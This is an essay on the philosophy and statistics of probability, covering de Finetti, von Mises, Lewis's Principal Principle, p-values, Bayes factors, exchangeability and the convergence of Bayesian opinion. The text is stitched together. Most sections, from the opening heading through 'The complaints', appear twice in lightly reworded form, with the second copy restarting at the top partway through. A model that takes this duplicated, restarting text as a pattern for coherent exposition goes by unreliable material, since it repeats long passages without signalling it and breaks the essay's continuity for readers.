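# Subjective Probability and Its Critics: Frequentist and Objective Bayesian Objections, and the Meaning of Probability in Physics

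## What subjective probability is, and who objects to it

Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertain events. Under its usual axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, a probability is never negative, a certainty has probability 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their separate probabilities. The axioms can be used to calculate new probabilities from known ones, but they don't specify where the first numbers come from or what the numbers measure. Mathematicians, philosophers and physicists have disagreed about that since the nineteenth century.

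A frequentist takes the sentence "this atom has a 50% probability of decaying within the hour" to mean that, in a long run of atoms of this kind, half decay within an hour. A subjective Bayesian takes it to express the speaker's degree of belief, or credence, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the speaker is. On this view, another person with the same evidence could settle on 40% without making a mistake. An objective Bayesian agrees that the 50% is a degree of belief but thinks the evidence determines it completely or almost completely, so the person who settled on 40% has misjudged the evidence. The 50% can also be a chance, a physical feature of the atom and its surroundings that would exist even if nobody had ever formed an opinion about it.

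No sharp boundary divides the two Bayesian camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a spectrum of views. People at one end ask only that beliefs obey the probability axioms, while people at the other think each body of evidence permits exactly one set of beliefs. Most Bayesians are somewhere in between.

### Belief as a betting price

If probability is confidence, we need a way to put a number on it. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working independently a few years later, both used betting to do this. On this analysis, a person's degree of belief in an event is 0.5 if $50 is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. They must be willing to do either because someone who might end up on either side of the deal has no reason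 to set the price too high or too low.

Betting has obvious faults as a way to measure belief. A hundred dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, some people dislike gambling, and a bet may affect the outcome, as when a large bet on sleeping well keeps the bettor awake. Later writers therefore ask only what price a person regards as fair, and they measure the prizes in utility (how much the person values them) instead of dollars.

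The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the axioms also uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the atom decays during the period the ticket covers. Anna would pay $30 for a ticket on the first half-hour and $25 for a ticket on the second, but she prices a ticket on the whole hour at $50. A bookmaker sells her the two half-hour tickets for $55 and buys the one-hour ticket from her for $50. If the atom decays in either half-hour, she collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the ticket she sold. If it doesn't decay within the hour, no ticket pays, so she loses $5 in either case.

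Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose prices break the axioms is open to one. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the axioms. Such a person's beliefs are called coherent.

Coherence rules out little. Anna can repair her prices by lowering the second ticket to $20, or by pricing the half-hours at $1 and $49. For an atom with a half-life of one hour, the law of radioactive decay gives about $29.30 and $20.70, but the Dutch book argument gives no reason to prefer those prices to $1 and $49.

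De Finetti accepted this. In *Probabilism* (1989), the English version of a 1931 essay, he explained that he denied probability any objective value in the sense that, however a person evaluates the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". His example was a numerologist who gives the lottery numbers 7 and 39 probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10. Coherence requires only that the numerologist give the pair a probability of at least 7/10, since the two shortfalls from certainty add up to at most 3/10. De Finetti thought the man crazy, but compared him to someone who finds castor oil delicious. Such a taste makes us shudder, but de Finetti asked what it would mean to say that the person is in error. Many critics have found the theory far too permissive for this reason. The philosopher Joseph Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues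 that the standard objections are largely unfounded because they overlook central parts of de Finetti's philosophy.

### Frequencies and chances

Frequentists want probabilities that experience can prove wrong. The simplest way to get them is finite frequentism, which defines the probability of an outcome as the share of actual cases in which it occurs. The English logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys among births, wrote in 1876 that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

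Defining probability as the frequency among actual cases makes it depend too heavily on which cases happen to occur. On this definition, a coin tossed once and then melted has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. Any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased, and an atom that is the only one of its kind was certain to decay when it did.

The mathematician Richard von Mises therefore moved to infinite sequences. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941), he defined a probability as the value that a relative frequency approaches as the number of trials grows without end, in a sequence he called a collective. In a collective, the frequency must approach a limit, and it must have the same limit in any subsequence chosen by a rule that uses only earlier results. The second condition makes a successful gambling system impossible, since betting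 only after three losses in a row, for example, does not change how often one wins.

Nobody has ever observed an infinite sequence, and a finite run of results, however long, is logically compatible with any limiting frequency. Von Mises answered that real straight lines are finite too, and geometry does well with infinite ones. That seems a fair defence of the idealisation, but it doesn't help with single events. He refused to assign a probability to any event except as a member of a sequence, and he declined to apply the theory to whether Napoleon really existed. One event also belongs to many sequences, so a man's probability of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. This is less of a problem for atoms, because physicists treat all atoms of an isotope in the same state as alike, which may be part of why frequencies look more natural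 in physics than in life insurance.

Philosophers who believe in objective chance hold that a single event can have a probability. Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a propensity, a disposition of a whole experimental arrangement to produce certain results. He wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics about a single radium atom. Critics complain that the word "propensity" does little more than name the thing that needed explaining. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), at first left the nature of chance open. He called himself a subjectivist and thought that science needs both credence and chance, because physicists have beliefs about chances, such as the chance that a tritium atom decays within a year.

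Lewis argued that chance also differs from frequency. If each of many tosses has a 50% chance of heads, then every possible frequency of heads has some chance of occurring, including frequencies far from one half. If chance were the same thing as frequency, a 50% chance of heads would guarantee that exactly half the tosses landed heads.

### From chance to belief

If chances exist, they ought to matter to what people believe. Lewis's rule for this, the Principal Principle, is the usual bridge between the two. Write $C$ for a reasonable person's initial degrees of belief, $X$ for the proposition that the chance of $A$ at some time is $x$, and $E$ for any further evidence that is "admissible" at that time. Then

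$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x.$$

Lewis's principle is that someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree, provided their other evidence is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only through its chance. Lewis imagines a person who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, although it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. That certainty may well be foolish, but given it, the right degree of belief in heads is still 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant to the next one only through what they indicate about the chance. A report from a witness who saw how the next toss landed is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly, and it properly overrides the chance.

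Mostly people are unsure what the chance is, and then the rule gives an average. Lewis supposes someone who believes to degree 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. This person's degree of belief in heads should be

$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

De Finetti denied that objective chances exist, so he needed no principle linking degrees of belief to them. He relied instead on exchangeability, the judgement that the order of outcomes in a sequence makes no difference to their probability.

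### Bayes' theorem, and two questions that run together

"Bayesian" comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities when data arrive. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and $P(H \mid D)$ is the posterior, its probability afterwards. $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call it the likelihood when they hold the data fixed and compare hypotheses.

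Suppose a sealed capsule contains atoms of a single isotope. It is either a fast one, whose atoms each have a 50% chance of decaying within an hour, or a slow one, with a 10% chance. Anna's degree of belief that the capsule is fast is 20%. She watches one atom for an hour, and it decays. Her posterior is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 0.56.$$

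The 50% and the 10% in this calculation are chances, while the 20% is a degree of belief. The Principal Principle lets Anna combine them. So it isn't odd to believe in chances and also use Bayes' theorem. Someone who believes in chances needs a way to learn their values, and Bayes' theorem provides one.

The result is the same if the capsule was drawn at random from a storeroom where 20% of the capsules are fast. In 1,000 such draws, on average, 200 capsules are fast and 100 of those give a decay, while 800 are slow and 80 of those give a decay. Of the 180 decays, 100 come from fast capsules, which is 56%. Every number is now a frequency, so a strict frequentist can accept the whole calculation. Von Mises accepted the same kind of calculation for urns. He called the hostility of some statisticians to Bayes' theory "completely unfounded", and held that the theorem gives a complete answer if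 the prior is known but no answer otherwise.

The debate mixes the question of what a probability statement means with the question of which statistical method to use. Von Mises thought probability meant frequency, but he welcomed Bayes' theorem as a method wherever the prior was itself a frequency. Lewis believed in objective chances, and in his account people learn about them by Bayesian updating. An argument that physics needs objective chances therefore doesn't count against Bayesian statistics, and showing that some Bayesian method often goes wrong in practice has no bearing on what "probability" means.

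### What the rival methods report

Frequentists and Bayesians begin to disagree over method when no known frequencies supply a prior probability for a hypothesis. Frequentist methods then do without a prior. The philosopher Jan Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, describes the frequentist view that a hypothesis is true or false and has no probability of its own, and that an inference is justified by the long-run performance of the procedure behind it.

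Suppose a laboratory watches 100 atoms for an hour and 60 of them decay. The hypothesis under test is that each atom had a 50% chance of decaying in that time. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. The American Statistical Association's 2016 *ASA Statement on p values* gives much the same informal definition. If 40 or fewer decays count as being as extreme as 60 or more, the p-value is 0.057. This means that a result at least this lopsided would have a 5.7% probability if the hypothesis were true, not that the hypothesis has a 5.7% probability of being true.

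A confidence interval gives a range of values instead of testing a single value. For 60 decays out of 100, a standard 95% interval for the chance of decay runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. The 95% refers to coverage, the share of repetitions in which the procedure would produce an interval containing the true value. It does not apply to this particular interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't.

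A Bayesian who began by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally probable would get a 95% range of about 50% to 69%, which is almost the same, and would say outright that the chance has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Von Mises noted that the two approaches generally agree in this way when there is plenty of data. The two sides still interpret their numbers quite differently.

Bayesians compare two hypotheses using the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, each averaged over that hypothesis's own prior. When Anna's single atom decayed, the Bayes factor for "fast" over "slow" was 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. That figure doesn't depend on her own 20%, so some Bayesians offer Bayes factors as a public measure of evidence that leaves out everyone's opinions.

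It works less well when a hypothesis is vague. Suppose one hypothesis is that the chance of decay is exactly 50%, and the other is that it is something else. If all values from 0 to 100% are equally probable under the second hypothesis, the 60 decays favour exactly 50%, but only by 1.1 to 1. If its probability is spread only over values from 50% to 70%, the same decays favour the second hypothesis by about 4.4 to 1, which counts as "moderate evidence" on a scale that Sprenger reproduces. Sprenger, who defends subjective Bayesianism, concedes that people who shape the prior differently will report different evidence from identical data.

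### The complaints

The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (2008) in the voice of an imagined anti-Bayesian. Gelman is a Bayesian, and the piece began as an April Fool's blog post, but he came to think the arguments were strong and should be accepted in some settings and refuted in others. He notes that everyone would use Bayesian inference where the prior has a physical basis, as in genetics, so the dispute is about all the other cases.

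Gelman's character complains that subjective priors "don't transfer well from person to person". He asks why a reader should believe the author's prior, and says a reader who did trust it could save effort by giving the author the data and asking for the posterior. This complaint reflects the frequentist's main demand, that science report facts about the world and not the analyst's state of mind. The character wants confidence intervals to have their stated coverage, and is annoyed that Bayesians think the reason an experiment stopped is irrelevant. He also repeats a dilemma from the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg: why be Bayesian if the prior is weak, and why collect new data if it is strong?

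The traditional reply is that differences in starting probabilities wash out as data accumulate. Suppose Ben starts at 50%, compared with Anna's 20%. After one decay he is at 83% and she is at 56%, still a large gap. If the first four atoms they watch all decay, both are above 99% and less than half a percentage point apart. Theorems guarantee such agreement in the long run, provided the two people give probability zero to the same propositions. But Sprenger points out that the theorems don't limit how long agreement can take, and scientists have to publish before the long run ends. I think the reply is reassuring where data are plentiful but weak elsewhere.

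## What subjective probability is, and who objects to it

Under the usual axioms of probability theory, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, a probability is never negative, a certainty has probability 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. These axioms can be used to calculate some probabilities from others, but they do not specify where the first probabilities come from or what a probability measures. Mathematicians, philosophers and physicists have disagreed about these questions since the nineteenth century.

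A frequentist takes the sentence "this atom has a 50% probability of decaying within the hour" to mean that, in a long run of atoms of this kind, half decay within an hour. A subjective Bayesian takes it to express the speaker's degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and thinks another person with the same evidence could settle on 40% without making a mistake. An objective Bayesian agrees that the 50% is a degree of belief but thinks the evidence fixes it, wholly or nearly so, and that the person at 40% has therefore misjudged the evidence. The 50% can also be understood as a chance, a physical feature of the atom and its surroundings that would exist even if nobody had ever formed an opinion about it.

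The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a spectrum between the two Bayesian camps. People at one end ask only that beliefs obey the axioms of probability and respond to new evidence by a fixed rule. People at the other end think each body of evidence permits exactly one set of beliefs. Most Bayesians are somewhere in between.

### Belief as a betting price

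If probability is confidence, there must be a way to measure it in numbers. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, independently a few years later, proposed using bets. A person's degree of belief in an event is 0.5 if $50 is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The same price must apply to buying and selling because someone who could end up on either side of the deal has no reason to name a price that is too high or too low.

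Bets are an imperfect measure of belief. A hundred dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, some people dislike gambling, and a large bet can affect the outcome, for example by keeping awake someone who bet on sleeping well. Later writers therefore ask only which price a person regards as fair, and count the prizes in units of utility (how much the person values them) instead of dollars.

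Betting also provides the best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the axioms. Suppose three tickets each pay $100 if the atom decays within a given period. Anna would pay $30 for the ticket covering the first half-hour and $25 for the one covering the second, but she prices the ticket covering the whole hour at $50. A bookmaker sells her the two half-hour tickets for $55 in total and buys the one-hour ticket from her for $50. If the atom decays within the hour, she collects $100 on one half-hour ticket and owes $100 on the ticket she sold. If it doesn't, no ticket pays, so she loses $5 either way.

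Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose prices break the axioms is open to one. A person whose prices obey them has coherent beliefs, and John Kemeny proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against such a person.

Coherence rules out very little. Anna can make her prices coherent by lowering the second ticket to $20, or by pricing the half-hours at $1 and $49. For an atom with a half-life of one hour, the law of radioactive decay gives about $29.30 and $20.70, but the Dutch book argument gives no reason to prefer those prices to silly ones like $1 and $49.

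In *Probabilism* (1989), the English version of a 1931 essay, de Finetti denied that probability has objective value, meaning that however a person evaluates the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". His example was a numerologist who gives the lottery numbers 7 and 39 probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10 of being drawn. Coherence requires him to give at least 7/10 to both being drawn, since his probabilities for each number not being drawn add up to 3/10, but it doesn't require him to give up his faith in the numbers. De Finetti thought the man crazy, and compared him to someone who finds castor oil delicious. We may shudder at that taste, but de Finetti questioned what it would mean to call it an error. Critics have found the theory far too permissive because it allows such beliefs. The philosopher Joseph Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy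 of probability*, argues that the standard objections are largely unfounded because they overlook central parts of de Finetti's philosophy.

### Frequencies and chances

Frequentists want probabilities to be facts about the world. The simplest version of their view, finite frequentism, defines the probability of an outcome as the share of actual cases in which it occurs. The English logician John Venn, discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, wrote in 1876 that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

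Defining probability as the frequency among actual cases ties it too closely to the outcomes that happen to occur. Under this definition, if someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its probability of heads is either 0 or 1, however well balanced it was. Any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition, and an atom that is the only one of its kind was certain to decay when it did.

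The mathematician Richard von Mises therefore moved to infinite sequences. His *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941) defines a probability as the value that a relative frequency approaches as the number of trials grows without end, in a sequence he called a collective. The frequency must approach the same value in any subsequence of the collective selected by a rule that uses only earlier results. This condition rules out a successful gambling system, so betting only after three losses in a row, for example, does not change how often one wins.

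Nobody has ever observed an infinite sequence, and a finite run of results, however long, is logically compatible with any limiting frequency. Von Mises answered that geometry works well with infinite straight lines, although real ones are finite. That seems a fair reply to the charge of idealisation, but it doesn't help with single events. He refused to assign a probability to any event except as a member of a sequence, and he declined to apply the theory to whether Napoleon really existed.

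A related difficulty is that one event belongs to many sequences. A man's probability of living to 80 depends on whether one counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Atoms pose less of a problem because physicists treat all atoms of an isotope in the same state as alike. This may be part of why frequencies look more natural in physics than in life insurance.

Believers in chance keep the single case. Karl Popper, who wanted to make sense of statements in quantum mechanics about one radium atom, proposed in 1957 that a probability is a propensity, a disposition of a whole experimental arrangement to produce certain results. Critics complain that the word "propensity" does little more than name the thing that needed explaining. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), did not try to settle what chance is. He called himself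 a subjectivist and thought that science needs both concepts, credence and chance, because among the things people have beliefs about is the chance that a tritium atom decays within a year. (He later proposed that chances are the probabilities in the laws of whichever theory best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the actual history of the universe.)

Lewis argued that chance also differs from frequency. If each of many tosses has a 50% chance of heads, then every possible frequency of heads has some chance of occurring, including frequencies far from one half. If chance and frequency were the same thing, the frequency could not differ from 50%.

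### From chance to belief

If chances exist, they ought to matter to what people believe. Lewis's rule for this, the Principal Principle, is the usual bridge between the two. Write $C$ for a reasonable person's initial degrees of belief, $X$ for the proposition that the chance of $A$ at some time is $x$, and $E$ for any further evidence that is "admissible" at that time. Then

$$C(A \mid X \text{ and } E) = x.$$

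Someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. Lewis imagines someone who is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, although it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. That certainty may well be foolish, but given it, the right degree of belief in heads is still 50%, because the earlier tosses matter to the next one only through what they indicate about the chance. A report from a witness who saw the coin land is inadmissible evidence, and it should override the chance.

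Mostly people are unsure what the chance is, and then the rule gives an average. Lewis supposes someone who believes to degree 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. This person's degree of belief in heads should be

$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

De Finetti saw no need for a principle linking degrees of belief to objective chances, since he held that there are no objective chances. He replaced it with exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the outcomes in a sequence makes no difference to their probability.

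### Bayes' theorem, and two questions that run together

"Bayesian" comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities when data arrive. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before taking the data into account, and $P(H \mid D)$ is the posterior, its probability after doing so. $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call it the likelihood when they hold the data fixed and compare hypotheses.

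Suppose a sealed capsule contains atoms of a single isotope. It is either a fast one, whose atoms each have a 50% chance of decaying within an hour, or a slow one, with a 10% chance. Anna's degree of belief that the capsule is fast is 20%. She watches one atom for an hour, and it decays. Her posterior is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 0.56.$$

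In this calculation, the 50% and the 10% are chances and the 20% is a degree of belief. The Principal Principle allows Anna to combine them. So someone who believes in chances can use Bayes' theorem without contradiction, and it is one way to learn what the chances are.

Suppose instead that the capsule came at random from a storeroom where 20% of the capsules are fast. In 1,000 such draws, on average, 200 capsules are fast, of which 100 give a decay, and 800 are slow, of which 80 give a decay. Of the 180 decays, 100 come from fast capsules, which is 56% again. Every number is now a frequency, so a strict frequentist can accept the whole calculation. Von Mises accepted the same kind of calculation, with urns in place of capsules. He held that Bayes' theorem answers the question completely if the prior is known but gives no answer otherwise, and he called the hostility of some statisticians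 to Bayes' theory "completely unfounded".

So the debate conflates the question of what a probability statement means with the question of which statistical method to use. Von Mises thought probability statements were about frequencies, but he welcomed Bayes' theorem as a method wherever the prior was itself a frequency. Lewis believed in objective chances and thought Bayesian updating was a reasonable way to learn about them. An argument that physics needs objective chances is therefore not an argument against Bayesian statistics, and showing that some Bayesian method often fails in practice does not affect what "probability" means.

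### What the rival methods report

The dispute over method begins when no known frequency can supply a prior probability for a hypothesis. Frequentist methods then do without a prior. On the frequentist view, as the philosopher Jan Sprenger describes it in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism* (2017), a hypothesis is simply true or false, and an inference is justified by how well the procedure behind it performs in the long run.

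Suppose a laboratory watches 100 atoms for an hour, 60 of them decay, and the hypothesis under test is that each atom had a 50% chance of decaying. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. *The ASA Statement on p values*, issued by the American Statistical Association in 2016, gives much the same informal definition. Here, data at least as extreme means 60 or more decays or 40 or fewer, so the p-value is 0.057. This means that a result at least this lopsided would occur about 5.7% of the time if the hypothesis were true, but people often misread it as a 5.7% probability that the hypothesis is true.

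A confidence interval gives a range of values rather than testing a single value. For 60 decays out of 100, a standard 95% interval for the chance of decay runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. The 95% is the procedure's coverage, the share of repetitions in which it would produce an interval containing the true value. It does not apply to this particular interval, which either contains the true value or doesn't.

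A Bayesian who began by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally probable would get almost the same 95% range, about 50% to 69%, and would say outright that the chance lies in it with 95% probability. Von Mises noted that the two approaches generally agree in this way when there is plenty of data. The two sides still interpret their numbers quite differently.

Bayesians compare two hypotheses using the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis, each averaged over that hypothesis's own prior. When Anna's single atom decayed, the Bayes factor for "fast" over "slow" was 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5. Her own 20% does not affect that figure, so some Bayesians offer Bayes factors as a public measure of evidence that leaves out everyone's opinions.

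This works less well when a hypothesis is vague. Suppose the rival to "the chance of decay is exactly 50%" is "it is something else", with all values from 0 to 100% equally probable. The 60 decays then favour exactly 50% slightly, by 1.1 to 1. If the vague hypothesis covers only values from 50% to 70%, the same decays favour the vague hypothesis by about 4.4 to 1, which counts as "moderate evidence" on a scale that Sprenger reproduces. Sprenger, who defends subjective Bayesianism, concedes that people who use differently shaped priors will report different evidence from identical data.

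### The complaints

In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) presented the case against Bayesian statistics in the voice of an imagined anti-Bayesian. Gelman is a Bayesian, and the piece began as an April Fool's blog post, but he came to think the arguments were strong and should be accepted in some settings and refuted in others. He notes that everyone would use Bayesian inference where the prior has a physical basis, as in genetics, so the dispute is about cases where it doesn't.

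Gelman's character complains that subjective priors "don't transfer well from person to person". He asks why a reader should believe the author's prior. A reader who really trusted it could save a lot of effort by giving the author the data and asking for a posterior. This complaint reflects the frequentist's main demand, that science deal in objective knowledge rather than the analyst's state of mind. The character wants confidence intervals to have their stated coverage, and is annoyed that Bayesians think it irrelevant why an experiment stopped when it did. He also repeats the statistician Andrew Ehrenberg's taunt that a weak prior leaves no reason to be Bayesian, a strong one leaves no reason to collect new data, and anything in between ducks the issue.

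The traditional reply is that data wash out the differences. Suppose Ben starts at 50% where Anna started at 20%. After one decay, he is at 83% and she is at 56%. If the first four atoms they watch all decay, both are above 99% and less than half a percentage point apart. Mathematicians have proved that such agreement comes in the long run, provided the two people give probability zero to the same propositions. But Sprenger points out that the theorems set no limit on how long this takes, and scientists have to publish before then. The reply is therefore weak unless data are plentiful.

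Sprenger replies that frequentist methods need judgement too. The 60 decays gave a p-value of 0.057 when a surplus and a shortage both counted as extreme. If only a surplus counts, the p-value is 0.028, which is below the 5% threshold that many fields use for declaring a finding. Somebody has to decide which departures to consider. The same dispute arose over experiments that the social psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011 as evidence for precognition. Bem counted only success rates above chance, and his critics insisted on counting departures in both directions. Still, a choice between two tests leaves much less room for opinion than a free choice of prior.

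Objective Bayesians also object to personal priors, but they keep degrees of belief. They want a formal rule that turns the evidence into a prior, so that Anna and Ben, who know the same things, have to start from the same number. Gelman's character rejects this too, arguing that there is "no good objective principle for choosing a noninformative prior", meaning one that favours no possibility over another. Suppose that four different isotopes would count as slow and only one as fast. Ben can defend his 50% as noninformative because it treats fast and slow alike, and Anna can defend her 20% equally well because it treats the five isotopes alike.

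## A bent coin: whether degrees of belief can account for stable frequencies

Suppose someone bends a coin and tosses it 1,000 times, and it lands heads 700 times. Another 1,000 tosses give 694 heads, and a stranger who has heard of neither result tosses it 1,000 times and gets 709. The frequentist's simplest objection to subjective probability is that this 70% cannot be an opinion. People could believe 50% or 90%, or never think about the coin, and it would still land heads about 70% of the time. In *The subjective theory*, the philosopher Donald Gillies raises the same difficulty about a uranium isotope. Anyone can use figures in a physics textbook to work out its probability of disintegrating within a year, and the answer looks as objective as the isotope's mass.

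A subjectivist can concede this point and accept objective chances as well as degrees of belief, as Lewis did. De Finetti rejected objective chances. He accepted the 700 heads as a fact about the past, but thought he could explain, without supposing that the coin has an unknown chance of heads, why people who watch the tosses come to expect heads about 70% of the time.

### Replacing the unknown chance

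His explanation starts from exchangeability. A person judges a series of tosses exchangeable if they give the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads, so that HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable.

This is weaker than judging the tosses independent, which would rule out learning about later tosses from earlier ones. Suppose Anna assigns probability 1/3 to HH, 1/3 to TT, and 1/6 each to HT and TH. Her probability for heads on the first toss is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If the first toss lands heads, her probability for heads on the second rises to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. She has learned from experience, and the calculation used only her beliefs about sequences of heads and tails.

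De Finetti's representation theorem applies to someone who would judge the tosses exchangeable however long they went on. For any such person there is exactly one probability distribution $F$, over the numbers $\theta$ from 0 to 1, such that

$$P(\text{a given sequence with } k \text{ heads in } n \text{ tosses}) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, dF(\theta).$$

A believer in chance would write down the same formula, taking $\theta$ to be the coin's unknown chance of heads, $F$ to be a prior over its possible values, and the tosses to be independent once $\theta$ is known. Conversely, every formula of this kind gives exchangeable beliefs. De Finetti's first proof covered only trials with two outcomes, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes, but mathematicians have extended the theorem to more general trials, and there is a quantum version.

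To see why the theorem holds, imagine a million tosses, of which $K$ land heads. Someone who thinks order irrelevant regards every arrangement of those heads as equally probable, so for them the first ten tosses are like ten tickets drawn from an urn of a million, $K$ of them marked "heads". With so many tickets, it hardly matters whether each one is put back before the next draw, so the draws are almost independent, each with a $K$ in a million probability of heads. The person doesn't know $K$, so they average over their opinions about it. As the imagined run gets longer, the approximation becomes exact and those opinions become $F$.

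So $F$ can be an opinion about how often the coin would land heads in a very long run, rather than a distribution over chances. This is why de Finetti thought we could do without the unknown chance. When a physicist says that the coin's chance of heads is probably near 0.7, de Finetti could take this to mean that the physicist judges the order of the tosses irrelevant and expects the long-run frequency of heads to be near 0.7. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) stresses that the gambler behaves only "as if" there were an unknown distribution, because for a subjective Bayesian a probability is the gambler's own belief and can't be unknown in that way.

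*Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) points out that the theorem can fail for a series that must end. If an urn holds one "heads" ticket and one "tails" ticket, and both are drawn without replacement, the orders HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but HH and TT are impossible. No $F$ can reproduce this, because ruling out HH would require $\theta$ to be 0 and ruling out TT would require it to be 1. De Finetti therefore needs an imaginary endless series, much as von Mises did. For a coin that could survive a million tosses, though, the theorem holds closely enough for predicting the next ten.

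### How opinions converge

Anna's probabilities for two tosses come from a uniform $F$, which spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this Beta(1,1). It belongs to a family in which Beta($a$,$b$) has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' theorem turns Beta($a$,$b$) into Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$), and the probability of heads on the next toss is

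$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

Ben starts with Beta(20,20). Like Anna, he gives heads a probability of 50% on the first toss, but he is much more confident that the long-run frequency is near one half. In the formula, his prior counts as 20 heads and 20 tails, while hers counts as one of each.

| Heads so far | Anna, from Beta(1,1) | Ben, from Beta(20,20) |
|---|---|---|
| None, before any tosses | 0.500 | 0.500 |
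| 7 in 10 | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.696 | 0.643 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.692 |

Anna and Ben end up within a percentage point of each other and of the observed frequency, though neither assumes that the coin has a chance of heads. De Finetti can therefore answer the frequentist that the 70% looks objective because people with different starting opinions arrive at it from the same tosses. In *The notion of subjective probability*, the philosopher Maria Carla Galavotti credits exchangeability with connecting frequency to degree of belief, and thinks subjectivism became a full interpretation of probability only when de Finetti made that connection in 1937.

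*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) goes further and says the theorem solves Hume's problem of induction, the problem of why the future should resemble the past. That claim seems too strong. Anna expects the future to resemble the past because she already treats past and future tosses as interchangeable, and Hume would have asked what justifies this.

### When opinions do not converge

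Coherence does not guarantee that anyone will reach 70%. Suppose Carl is certain that the long-run frequency is exactly one half. His beliefs are exchangeable and coherent, yet after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses he still gives heads a probability of 50%. Someone who spreads their belief evenly from 0 to 0.6 and rules out anything higher will end up stuck near 0.6. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) state in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that a person's beliefs about a coin will close in on the true value if and only if their prior gives some probability to every interval around it.

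Some subjectivists therefore add a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls regularity, that anything possible must get a positive probability. The rule goes beyond coherence, and even Anna's open-minded prior breaks it, because she gives probability zero to the coin landing heads on every toss for ever. After a million heads in a row, she would be almost certain of heads on the next toss and would give about even odds to another million heads, but she would still give the endless run probability zero.

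There is also no deadline for this convergence, as Sprenger pointed out. Someone who starts with a Beta(10,000, 10,000) prior still gives heads a probability of about 0.51 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, and for any number of tosses, some coherent prior is concentrated enough that the results would barely change it. Diaconis and Freedman showed in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) that a group can have something like a deadline if everyone's prior gives at least a certain minimum of probability to all reasonable ranges of values. Everyone's posterior must then concentrate near the observed proportions at a rate that can be calculated in advance. But coherence doesn't require anyone's prior to meet that minimum.

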